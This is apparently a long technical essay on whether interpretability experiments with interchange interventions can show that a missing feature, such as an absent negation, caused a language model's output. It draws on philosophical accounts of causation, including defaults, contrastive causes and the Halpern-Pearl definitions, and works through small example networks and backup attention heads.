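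Simple alignment maps can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one even when the most complex map fits both. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Comparing IIA across maps of different complexity is therefore more informative than looking only at the highest IIA.

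Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much accuracy an investigator should give up for a simpler map, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues feel that the Pythia curves support linear representations, but they admit they can't formally justify this.

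Preferring simple maps also brings back some dependence on how the hidden state is described. Rewriting the hidden state in nonlinear coordinates makes a linear map nonlinear, and may make a complicated map simple. Counting all invertible linear maps as equally simple avoids this problem for the linear symmetries of real networks, but not for arbitrary coordinates.

The high-level model can also vary in complexity. Suppose a network misses the "not" in one sentence and gives the wrong answer. A model with a negation variable taken from the text mispredicts the network's answer, whereas a longer model with an exception for that sentence fits perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that saying a network misrepresents something seems to require favoring some models over others that may be more accurate. To say that the network wrongly treated the sentence as having no negation, we have to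 prefer the simpler model despite its worse fit.

### Stating which assumptions make the answer unique

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends stating exactly what the evidence can determine. Its central idea is identifiability. Explanations that the evidence can't distinguish form a class, and a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every explanation in a class and different values for different classes. For an absent feature, the quantity might be the change in the output when "no negation" replaces "negation". If two alignment maps fit every swap in the data but predict different changes for the sentence in question, the data don't identify that change.

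The paper's example is a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. Negation raises the same problem, because adding "not" also makes a sentence longer. Unless length varies independently of negation, a swap that appears to install "no negation" may install "short sentence" instead.

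How uniquely the alignment map must be determined depends on its purpose. *Causality is Key* suggests that steering a model may require identifying only the subspace for a concept, whereas editing the model's knowledge requires identifying individual coordinates. Installing a feature's absence is closer to steering, because swapping the contents of a subspace has the same effect whichever axes are chosen within it.

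This approach states its assumptions explicitly, but they may still be false. Identifiability theorems usually assume that a set of underlying variables generated the data, and interpretability researchers don't know what those variables are. Even if researchers recover one from a hidden state, they still need interventions to test whether the network uses it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited 10 papers and found none with a section devoted to identification assumptions. Instead, the papers often offered a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They write that "[v]alidation is not identification", and a high IIA is validation in this sense. A claim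 about an absent feature also needs a reason to rule out the other maps and models that fit.

### When several models still fit

Even explicit restrictions may leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms align causally with the same network, and a single algorithm can align with different subspaces.

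Some of this flexibility is harmless. In the equality task, a model with a variable for the left pair alone is compatible with a model that has variables for both pairs, because it only leaves out the variable for the right pair. A network may also store the same variable in two subspaces. Both subspaces can then be genuine, and an investigator who swaps only one may underestimate the effect of the variable's absence.

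The problem is serious when two models fit the available swaps but make different predictions about the absence in question. An investigator should then look for an input on which those predictions differ. For the conjunction network, (1, 1) and (0, 1) cannot distinguish the ordinary model from its rival, because both models predict the same result for every swap of the first condition into those runs. On (0, 0), the ordinary model predicts that installing the first condition leaves the answer False, while the rival predicts True. The rotated swap gives −0.52, which counts as False. But this result decides between the models only if there is a reason to prefer the rotation to the lookup table, which would give whichever answer the investigator had trained it to produce.

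## Which of two values is the absence

Suppose an investigator has good reasons for choosing an alignment map, and swaps of the negation variable change the answer as the high-level model predicts. The swaps show that the network's answer depends on which of its two values the variable has, but they can't show which value is an absence, because the test gives the same result if we exchange the values' names.

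### Renaming the values

Let f be the rule that computes the negation variable, so f(x) is 1 if the sentence pair x contains a negation and 0 if it doesn't. A second rule, g, computes the output from that variable and the rest of the input. Without an intervention, the model outputs g(f(x), x). For a swap with base b and source s, the model predicts g(f(s), b).

Now rename the values so that 1 means "no negation" and 0 means "negation". To keep the model's ordinary outputs the same, the rules become

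f\*(x) = 1 − f(x)

g\*(v, x) = g(1 − v, x)

After a swap, the renamed model predicts

g\*(f\*(s), b) = g(1 − (1 − f(s)), b) = g(f(s), b)

This prediction is the same as before the renaming. The network's output after the swap is also the same, because the formula h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b) doesn't depend on what the values are called. The same pairs pass, so the IIA doesn't change. The loss that DAS minimizes is also the same, so a search from the same starting rotation finds the same subspace. The argument works for any one-to-one renaming, and we can apply it to several variables in turn.

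Splitting the score by direction doesn't show which value is the absence. The neuron swap's one failure in the conjunction network counted as a failure to install the first condition's presence, but once the values are renamed, the same failure counts as a failure to install its absence. An investigator who wants to test an absence therefore has to decide beforehand which value is the absence.

The two values may play different roles in the rules of a high-level model, and renaming them preserves that difference. In a conjunction, one value of the first condition makes the output False whatever the second condition is, while the other leaves the output dependent on the second condition. But this doesn't identify the absence, because in a network that computes "or", the presence of the condition determines the output. The sentence task lacks even this asymmetry, because exchanging the values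 of both the negation variable and the word-relation variable leaves the rule for the answer unchanged.

### Identical equations with different causes

Philosophers found a similar gap when they tried to identify causes from causal models. Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, compares three stories. In the first, an MI6 agent gives poison to a president's chef, and a CIA agent who sees this abandons a plan to use explosives. The chef poisons the food and the president dies. In the second, Aunt Em sees a tornado coming and runs to the storm cellar. She survives, but the tornado destroys the house. In the third, a switch directs current to a light through either a left or a right wire, and someone has set it to Left.

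All three stories fit the same equations:

first route = start

second route = not start

outcome = first route or second route

| | Assassination | Tornado | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | MI6 agent provides poison | Tornado comes | Switch is at Left |
| First route | Chef poisons the food | Aunt Em is in the cellar | Current flows on the left |
| Second route | CIA agent sets off explosives | House stays intact | Current flows on the right |
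| Outcome | President dies | Aunt Em survives | Light is on |
| Did the start cause the outcome? | Yes | No | No |

The last row gives Gallow's judgements, which most people would probably share. Aunt Em survived in spite of the tornado, not because of it. But the three models are isomorphic, which means that a one-to-one mapping between the values of any two models preserves the equations and pairs actual values with actual values. Gallow points out that the models would still be isomorphic if the house variable were recoded so that 1 meant "destroyed". A theory that uses only the equations and the actual values therefore implies the same judgement in all three cases.

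Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, attributes this kind of failure to a missing distinction between a system's default states and deviations. A variable has its default value when nothing acts on it, and its other values are deviant. In the assassination story, the second route has its default value, since the CIA agent does nothing. In the tornado story, the corresponding value is deviant, since the house is destroyed. Neither position of the switch is more of a default than the other.

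Gallow offers some rough ways to recognize a default. We naturally describe a default by saying that nothing happened, we expect it to persist if left alone, and we imagine it when we suppose a deviant event away. When we suppose that the chef did not poison the food, we imagine an ordinary meal, not the chef shooting the president. Supposing a default away is harder because there may be many alternatives. Defaults can come in degrees. Standing about is more of a default for the chef than cooking a normal meal, which is more of a default than cooking a poisoned one.

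For sentences, these marks favour "no negation" as the default. To remove the negation from "The people are not playing sitars", we just drop the "not". To add one to "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", we have to choose among "A man is not talking", "No man is talking" and several others.

The marks are less helpful inside the network. When a layer adds nothing to the residual stream, the negation variable keeps its value, whether or not the state encodes a negation. In this respect, the variable is more like the switch than the chef.

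### Objections to defaults

Several kinds of norm could also determine a default. Halpern and Hitchcock, whom McDonald quotes in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, allow moral obligations, social conventions, prototypes and statistics to count. McDonald objects that a complete theory would have to specify which of these matter and how to weigh them when they conflict. Causation would also no longer be independent of minds and language if it depended on things like who may borrow pens from the department office.

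Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that adding defaults to causal models makes them less clear, doesn't solve the problems it is meant to, and fits poorly with the most plausible psychological account of how norms affect thinking. They would instead require a model to include enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation. McDonald finds this too vague and proposes that a model must explicitly include any variable that carries part of one variable's effect on another.

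Gallow replies that Blanchard and Schaffer's cases involve possibilities we aren't willing to take seriously, whereas nothing in the assassination or tornado stories is far-fetched. The stories are simplified, but so are systems of a few idealized neurons with the same equations, and the simple model is exactly right for those systems.

Another argument for defaults is that two people may accept the same causal model and still disagree about what caused an outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock take this as a sign that the two people assume different defaults. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, thinks this argument is vulnerable if it is meant to describe how people reason, because Blanchard and Schaffer can reply that people adjust their models instead.

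We can't identify which value of the negation variable is the absence by adding variables to the model, because the names of the two values can be exchanged however many variables the model has. An investigator who wants to call one value the absence needs a reason from outside the equations.

### Naming both alternatives

Perhaps we can make a causal claim without specifying which value is the absence. Schaffer argues in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causation relates four things: c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. A swap fits this form well. If the base has no negation and the source has one, a successful swap supports the claim that "no negation" rather than "negation" caused "entails" rather than "neutral". Renaming the values changes the words in this claim but not the states they refer to.

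The contrast in a causal claim also has to match the swap that tested it. Replacing "no negation" with "negation" doesn't test the contrast between an ordinary sentence and one containing "hardly", or between a short sentence and a long one. Stating both alternatives makes this limit explicit, while "the absence of negation caused the answer" states only one and leaves the reader to supply the other.

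Schaffer thinks that everyday causal claims also leave out the contrasts and that context supplies them. In *Causal Contextualism* (2012), he imagines an engineer who says that poor road conditions caused an accident, and a detective who denies this and blames a drunk driver. On a contextualist view, both may speak truly. *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (2015) disputes Schaffer's arguments that the truth of such claims depends on context. This dispute matters less for a swap, because the base and source fix the alternatives whatever "cause" ordinarily means.

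The contrastive account therefore makes clear how to interpret a swap result, but it doesn't show that absence is a special kind of cause, because it treats "no negation rather than negation" in the same way as "singular rather than plural".

### If absences cannot be causes

Some philosophers deny that absences are causes. Phil Dowe's *Physical Causation* (2000), which Hitchcock (2001) mentions as an important alternative to counterfactual theories, explains causal processes in terms of conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. James Woodward notes, in The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, that theories requiring a connecting process rule out absences as causes, since presumably no such process can connect an absence to an effect. Helen Beebee also denies that omissions are causes, though she accepts that an absence can help to explain an effect. Hitchcock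 (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, cites David Lewis and Schaffer as holding that omissions can be causes.

To these sceptics, both of the values compared in a swap are presences. BERT still computes a hidden state for a sentence without "not", and the computer stores each number in that state as a physical pattern, even if the number is zero. Dowe could accept that this pattern leads to the output through an ordinary physical process. Beebee could say that the missing "not" explains why the network was in this state instead of another. Neither would have to say that the missing word caused the answer.

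A successful swap is therefore not evidence against scepticism about absences, because the sceptic and the believer expect the same output after every swap and disagree only about how to describe it. It does conflict with the stronger claim that "no negation" has no causal role in the network under any description, since something physical carries that value and replacing it changes the answer.

### Why some absences seem more like causes

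If absences can be causes, there seem to be far too many causes. Woodward gives the example of not having been hit by a large meteor five minutes earlier. If the meteor had struck, Woodward would not have written a certain paragraph, but few people would say that the meteor's absence caused it. But it seems natural to say that an absence of food caused the death of someone locked in a room.

Woodward explains the difference by invariance, which is how well a causal relationship would hold up if other things changed. A person deprived of food indefinitely will die in almost any circumstances. The exact words of a paragraph depend on much more than the lack of a meteor, and a phone call at the wrong moment could have changed them.

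This gives a mixed result for the negation variable. In the sentence task, changing the negation reverses the right answer for either word relation, so the answer's dependence on negation is highly invariant. But the link between "no negation" and the answer "entails" holds for only one of the two relations. In the conjunction network, the link between the first condition's absence and the answer False is stronger, because it holds whether or not the second condition is met.

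In *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, on The Brains Blog, Thomas Blanchard asks whether normality could explain these judgements without invariance. Starvation is abnormal and a lack of meteors is normal, so a theory that counts only abnormal absences as causes implies the same judgements. Blanchard also mentions influence, which is how much the timing and manner of the effect depend on those of the cause. Withdrawing food earlier or more gradually changes how and when the person dies, whereas the lack of a meteor has little influence on the wording of a paragraph.

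In reply, Woodward suggests varying normality while keeping the relationship fixed. Food deprivation was common in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, but Woodward doubts that this would make people less willing to call it a cause of death. This is a guess about what an experiment would find. Woodward thinks both factors matter, and that normality matters more when people select one cause from several.

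The same separation is easy to make in a network. We can make negation rare or common in the test sentences while keeping the weights frozen, and the result of the swap for any given base and source stays the same. If "because there was no negation" then sounds like a better or worse explanation, the change comes from our expectations about sentences, not from the network.

But invariance doesn't identify the absence either. Lack of food reliably leads to death, and so does the presence of a strong poison. Woodward's proposal helps us decide which absences deserve mention once we know they are absences.

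### Skipping a layer and widening the alternatives

People who explain networks also have to choose which layers to mention. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow, 2018) argues that a good theory of causation must be model-invariant, meaning that whether C counts as a cause of E must not change when we remove an inessential variable. Gallow starts with production, in which an unbroken chain of deviant values links cause to effect, and shows that this simple relation fails the requirement.

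Three units are enough to illustrate the problem. Let A be 1 if a sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let

B = max(1 − A, 0)

C = max(1 − B, 0)

For a sentence with "not", the activations are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. If activity is deviant and silence is the default, A doesn't produce C, because the chain passes through B, which is silent. If we leave B out of the model without changing the network, the model becomes C = A, and A does produce C.

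Gallow therefore weakens production until verdicts no longer depend on such omissions, so that production is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Model-invariance seems a sensible demand for networks, where an explanation nearly always skips some layers. Whether a missing "not" caused the answer shouldn't depend on whether the explanation mentions layer 10. But Gallow's causal models include a list of default values, which still have to be chosen.

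McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that causation is relative to a space of possibilities called a modal profile. Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Whether she pecked because the chip was red depends on which colours we treat as possible. If we hold the factory's range of colours fixed, every red chip is scarlet, so she would peck at any red chip. If the chip could have been any colour, she would ignore most shades of red, so a model with the values "red" and "not red" is inaccurate.

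McDonald concludes that the chip's redness caused the peck relative to the first set of possibilities but not the second. "Not red" means cyan in the factory yard, but any colour except red in the wider space.

A missing "not" works the same way. If "not" is the only negating word in the test sentences, a sentence without it has no negation, and we can explain the "entails" output by the absence of "not". If the sentences can also contain "hardly" or "never", a sentence can lack "not" and still be negative. The absence of "not" then no longer guarantees the same answer, though the absence of any negation might.

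On this view, which McDonald calls causal relativism, the facts still determine what causes what once somebody has fixed the possibilities. A swap experiment already requires researchers to choose a set of base and source inputs, and they should state that set when they make a claim about an absence.

Gallow's and McDonald's views are compatible. Gallow wants verdicts to survive a change of model and McDonald lets them vary, but they discuss different changes. An investigator could hold the possible sentences fixed, as McDonald's view requires, and still insist that skipping a layer must not change the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats relativity to a model and relativity to defaults as compatible.

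### Looking for a default inside the network

An investigator who still wants an absent value could look for one in the network or its inputs. There are at least four plausible candidates, and they aren't always the same value. The table compares them for negation, the carry when a network adds three numbers, and whether a subject is singular or plural.

| Candidate for the default | Negation | Carry from three ones digits | Number of the subject |
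| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value on inputs that lack the condition | No negation | 0 | Singular or plural, depending on which one we call the condition |
| Commonest value | Neither, if half the sentence pairs contain a negation | 1 | Depends on the texts |
| Value on a neutral input | Whatever the network computes for an empty sentence | 0, if the input is 0 + 0 + 0 | Whatever the network computes for a text with no subject |
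| Value at which a later unit is silent | Depends on the unit | Depends on the unit | Depends on the unit |

The first candidate is the most useful because a swap already uses it and it doesn't depend on the coordinates of the hidden state. But someone has to choose "negation" rather than "affirmation" as the condition. In the sentence task, the extra word "not" makes that choice natural. The choice is less clear for the missing licensor, because "The consultant" has as many words as "No consultant", and the reason to call one of them the absence comes from grammar.

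The value chosen as the absence isn't always the most common one. When two numbers with random digits are added, no carry is slightly more common than a carry, so the absent value is also the most common. With three numbers, there are 1,000 combinations of digits, of which 220 produce no carry, 660 a carry of 1, and 120 a carry of 2. "No carry" is still the absence of something, but it is now much less common than a carry.

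A neutral input is hard to define. An empty sentence contains no negation, but the training data may include few empty sentences, and the network's hidden state on one may differ from its state on an ordinary sentence without "not". A text with no subject is neither singular nor plural. Its hidden state still has some component in the subspace for number, but that doesn't make singular or plural the default.

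Looking for a silent unit seems more promising because it relies on the network's own parts. Gallow treats dormancy as a neuron's default on the grounds that a neuron stays dormant unless another neuron stimulates it. This suits the idealized neurons in philosophers' diagrams, but an artificial neuron with a positive bias can be active when its incoming signal is zero.

The conjunction network, with output 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ − 1.8 in the rotated coordinates, shows how silence can point either way. We can insert a ReLU unit that reads y₁, the first condition's coordinate, in one of two ways:

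u = max(y₁ − 0.5, 0), with output 2.56u + 0.60y₂ − 1.8

u′ = max(0.5 − y₁, 0), with output −2.56u′ + 0.60y₂ − 0.52

The first network's unit is silent when the condition fails, and the second network's unit is silent when it holds. Both networks give the original outputs on all four inputs, and their outputs match each other after each of the 16 swaps of y₁. If silence marked the absent value, that value would be "fails" in the first network and "holds" in the second, although no swap of y₁ distinguishes the two networks.

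The units in these different networks can fairly be described as having their own defaults, since reordering ReLU neurons or multiplying them by positive numbers never turns an inactive one into an active one. But a single network can contain both u and u′, and then someone has to choose which unit's default to use.

The residual stream has no such unit, so the investigator would have to pick a direction, a sign and a zero point. This brings back the dependence on a basis that swaps were supposed to avoid. Using the value at which the incoming signal is zero doesn't help, because shifting the origin can make either value of y₁ zero. Many language models also use smoother functions than ReLU, so their units rarely output exactly zero.

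### Days of the week

Some variables have no absent value. Suppose a network has to output the day that comes two days after Monday. Its high-level model has a variable with seven values, none of which represents the absence of a day. There are 5,040 ways to rename these values without changing the IIA, provided the rules change to match.

If this variable had only the values "Monday" and "not Monday", the model could not predict a single output when an intervention set it to "not Monday", because the answer could be any day except Wednesday. A swap needs a specific source day, such as Friday, which should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. That result supports the contrastive claim that Monday rather than Friday caused "Wednesday" rather than "Sunday". If Monday and Friday were the only days in the questions, "not Monday" would mean Friday, just as "not red" means cyan in Alice's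 yard.

Averaging the other six days doesn't produce a state for "not Monday" either. If the network stored the days at equal distances around a circle, the average of all seven would be the centre, and the average without Monday would be one sixth of the radius from the centre, on the side opposite Monday. That point is equally close to Thursday and Friday, but no day is stored there.

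## From an average score to the cause of one output

An explanation by absence, such as "BERT answered 'entails' to this sentence pair because the pair contained no negation", usually concerns a single output, whereas IIA is an average over many pairs of inputs. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) draws the corresponding distinction between type causality (smoking causes lung cancer) and actual causality (one man's smoking caused his cancer last year). A high IIA supports a general claim about how a network uses a variable, but it can be misleading about a particular prompt.

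Suppose an investigator pairs each of 100 base inputs with 100 sources and gets an IIA of 99%. The 100 failures among these 10,000 swaps could all involve the same base input, in which case every swap on that input failed. Even a perfect IIA doesn't show that a feature's absence mattered on a given input, because a swap also counts as a success when the high-level model predicts no change and the answer stays the same.

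To test a claim about one prompt, the investigator has to use that prompt as the base and start from the answer the network gave, right or wrong. Each source must contain the condition that the prompt lacks. For the pair about a man in a taxi, the sources would be sentences with a negation, and installing "negation" should change "entails" to "neutral". The sources should otherwise vary as much as possible, for example in length and subject.

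If the variable has only two values, every source whose value differs from the original input's installs the same value, so the answers should agree. Disagreement suggests that the subspace carries something besides the variable, as the first neuron does in the conjunction network. If 60 randomly chosen sources of this kind all change the answer, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such sources would leave it unchanged.

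### When either absence is enough

Even on the right prompt, swaps can fail to reveal an absence that mattered. The conjunction network outputs True only if both of its conditions hold, and on the input (0, 0) neither does. The table shows the results of swapping in the first condition from (1, 0), the second from (0, 1), or both.

| First condition | Second condition | Output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
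| Absent | Absent | −1.80 | False |
| Present | Absent | −0.52 | False |
| Absent | Present | −1.20 | False |
| Present | Present | 0.08 | True |

Neither single swap changes the answer, but the last row shows that making both swaps does. The answer is overdetermined, because each absence is enough to make it False without the other. An investigator who tried only the single swaps would wrongly conclude that neither absence mattered.

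The last row needs a swap that takes each condition from its own source, as in some of the swaps that Geiger and colleagues ran on BERT. If P₁ and P₂ are the projections onto the two conditions' subspaces, and s and t are the two sources, the altered state is

h′ = h_b + P₁(h_s − h_b) + P₂(h_t − h_b)

The network answers False on both sources as well as on the base, so only the combination produces True.

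Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who intervene on one component at a time will systematically miss overdetermined causes. At the time, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also notes that the effects of several components often add up, and each effect is then detectable.

The effects add up in the conjunction network too. Installing the first condition raises the output by 1.28, and installing the second raises it by 0.60. Either absence alone is enough to make the answer False, but the exact output of −1.80 depends on both. Recording the log odds as well as the answer would therefore show that both absences contribute.

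Mueller also recommends both switching components off and switching them on, since each can miss what the other finds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that switching components off cannot fully recover an OR gate, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adds that switching them on cannot fully recover an AND gate.

Removing one condition at a time from (1, 1) shows that the conjunction network uses both conditions. But to explain its answer on (0, 0), we still have to start from (0, 0) and try combinations of conditions.

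*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs of the network, one for each combination. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, that is more than 10⁴³ runs. A high-level model with two yes-or-no variables needs only four, which makes the search manageable but limits it to the variables the investigator thought to include.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

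Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions have the same outline:

1. The proposed cause and the effect both happened.
2. Changing the proposed cause would have prevented the effect, possibly under a contingency, which means that some other variables are held at specified values.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

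The versions differ in the contingencies they allow. The original and updated definitions let other variables be set to values they did not actually have, provided a further check shows that the proposed cause still suffices for the effect. The modified definition only lets other variables be held at their actual values.

Halpern compares the definitions on a forest fire where lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, either of which would have burned down the forest. The input (0, 0) has the same structure. Under the first two definitions, we may suppose that the second condition is present. The answer is then True if the first condition is present (0.08) and False if it is absent (−1.20), so the first condition's absence is a cause. By the same argument, the second condition's absence is also a cause, with outputs of 0.08 and −0.52.

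The modified definition rules out this contingency because the second condition was actually absent. If we keep it absent, adding the first condition leaves the answer False. The answer becomes True only if we change both, so the two absences together are a cause, and each is part of a cause.

A two-source swap implements the first kind of contingency directly, because one source changes the proposed cause and the other sets the contingency. The investigator can freeze a variable at its actual value by using the base input as its source. This matters when the variable is in a later layer and would otherwise change in response to the first swap.

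The three definitions differ only slightly here. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two. All three also agree on but-for causes, where changing one variable is enough to prevent the effect. On (0, 1), installing the first condition changes False to True, so a single swap shows that its absence is a cause under all three definitions.

### Backups that hide a cause

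A swap can also have no effect because something else takes over. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Philosophers call this preemption. It differs from overdetermination because Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

The modified definition gets the intuitive answer by freezing "Billy's rock hits the bottle" at its actual value, "no". If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that the same argument doesn't work for Billy because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, so we cannot freeze "Suzy's rock hits" at "no".

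A small network can do the same with the absence of a negation. Suppose two units, p and k, are both 1 when a sentence pair contains no negation, and a backup unit b takes over if p fails:

b = max(k − p, 0)

output = p + b − 0.5

The network answers "entails" if the output is above zero and "neutral" otherwise. The table shows interventions on a pair without a negation.

| Intervention | p | k | b | Output | Answer |
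| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | entails |
| Set p to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | entails |
| Set p to 0, freeze b at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | neutral |
| Set k to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | entails |
| Set p and k to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | neutral |

Changing p alone does not affect the answer, but changing p while the backup, k, is frozen does, which shows that p produced the answer. No similar freeze makes the answer depend on k, so "no negation" caused the answer through p and not through k. An investigator who changes the sentence itself, or a subspace that both units read, changes p and k together and finds that "no negation" is an ordinary but-for cause.

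Mueller identifies the backup heads in GPT-2's name task, described earlier, as a case of preemption. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads that normally copy the name lowers the log odds of the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

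Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement of the intact network. They therefore measure how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a known backup above an unrelated head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they froze the outputs of the heads they had found at their original values, removing the main heads did much more damage, which is the contingency that the modified definition requires.

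Their experiments set the heads' outputs to zero, a doubtful replacement value. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead copy values from another prompt, and explicitly base their method on Halpern's contingencies. Without freezing any later components, they found that the backups had a larger effect than the main heads (0.74 against 0.14). When they averaged over different sets of frozen later components, the main heads had the larger effect (1.16 against 0.60).

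Freezing as many later components as possible made the search for important heads worse in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, the search found heads more specific to the task, but removing them did less damage. Freezing is therefore better suited to testing a suspected cause than to finding one automatically.

### Backups or counterweights

Do these backups really switch on? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true and gradually changed the main signal for the answer. Let λ be 1 at the signal's natural value and −1 at its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows

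contribution = own + γλ

where own and γ are constants. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the main signal falls. A component that switched on only after the signal had failed would produce a bend instead of a straight line.

Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between fairly well. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that some apparent backups constantly oppose the main signal, and that their opposition becomes visible when that signal weakens. But the main experiments cover one task, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't fit the law.

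The conclusion about the main component is the same on either account, because the investigator can freeze the later component at its actual value whether or not that value is zero. The conclusion about the later component may differ, because a dormant backup did nothing in the original run, while a counterweight may have been pushing against the answer. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so to tell the two apart on one prompt, the investigator has to vary the signal on that prompt.

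### Finding the inputs where a model fits

Li and colleagues give results for groups of inputs, which are more specific than a global average but less specific than a result for one prompt. They group interchangeable inputs into "buckets", using only inputs that the network gets right. In a good bucket, at least 98% of the pairs must be interchangeable. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

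In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" about a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The high-level variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of all input pairs were interchangeable, but inputs with the relevant statement in one of the first three positions or the last were largely interchangeable with one another. A classifier given only the position selected inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%. One that used sparse autoencoder features of the hidden state reached 98%.

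If a new prompt belongs to a good bucket, that is better evidence than a global IIA that a swap will behave as predicted. It doesn't justify the claim that an absence caused the answer. The 98% threshold allows exceptions. In a bucket of 200 inputs, one input could fail when paired with each of the other 199, and 99% of the pairs would still be interchangeable.

A more serious problem is that the variable may never change within a bucket. In the task "(A and B) or C", "A and B" was always false in the bucket where the proposed explanation worked. If C is also false in a prompt from this bucket, the right answer is False. It would be True if "A and B" were true, so the absence of "A and B" made a difference. But no source in the bucket has "A and B" true, so no swap within the bucket can test this.

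The same problem affects their experiment on the languages spoken in cities. The learned subspace in Llama-3.1-8B had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within buckets made up mostly of cities that share a language, English or Spanish. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so success there is little evidence of what would happen if the cities' languages differed.

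An investigator can still use the method by looking up one prompt's own swaps instead of its bucket's average. The relevant swaps use the prompt as the base and take their sources from inputs where the missing condition is present, even if those inputs are in another bucket. Li and colleagues leave out prompts that the network answered wrongly, so the investigator has to run the swaps for those prompts separately.

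### Coarse and fine models

A high-level model omits almost everything in the network, so we should ask whether a verdict about what caused an output would still hold if we added some of the detail back. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) left open whether actual causation can apply across models at different levels. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) studies what happens when we add variables to a model without changing the relations among the existing ones.

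A but-for cause remains a cause however much detail is added to the model, provided the coarse model was accurate. If installing the first condition changes the answer on (0, 1), it still does so in any such extension, because the extension preserves that relation, so it remains true that the condition's absence caused the answer.

Verdicts that depend on a contingency are less secure. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. The updated definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because it would have saved the person if there had been poison. Once we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

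Halpern proves that such changes can go on forever. Suppose A and B are both 1 and are causally unrelated. We add a variable X that is normally 1, and let B become 0 if A and X are both 0. The updated definition then counts A as a cause of B, under the contingency that X is 0. Another variable can cancel this effect, a further one can restore it, and so on. The modified definition doesn't let us set X to 0 as a contingency, but adding X still makes A part of a cause of B.

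Halpern's remedy is to exclude contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. If it is abnormal for an added variable to depart from its own equation, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but not the reverse, with an exception for causes made up of several variables. This requires judging what is normal, much like the judgements about default values in the previous section.

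The overdetermined absences show why this matters for networks. Here is another network that computes the same conjunction:

u₁ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

u₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

u₃ = max(1 − x₁ − x₂, 0)

output = 0.5 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃

Unit u₁ is active when only the first condition is missing, u₂ when only the second is missing, and u₃ when both are. On (0, 0), only u₃ is active and the output is −0.5, or False. If we make the first condition present but hold u₂ at its actual value of zero, the output becomes 0.5, or True. Under the modified definition, the first condition's absence is therefore a cause by itself, whereas in the original network it was only part of one.

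The coarse model fits both networks, and setting x₁ and x₂ gives the same answers in both. The model is therefore enough to establish that the two absences together made the difference, but not whether each is a cause in its own right. Halpern considers the corresponding change in the forest fire example reasonable, because the extra variables describe how the fire came about.

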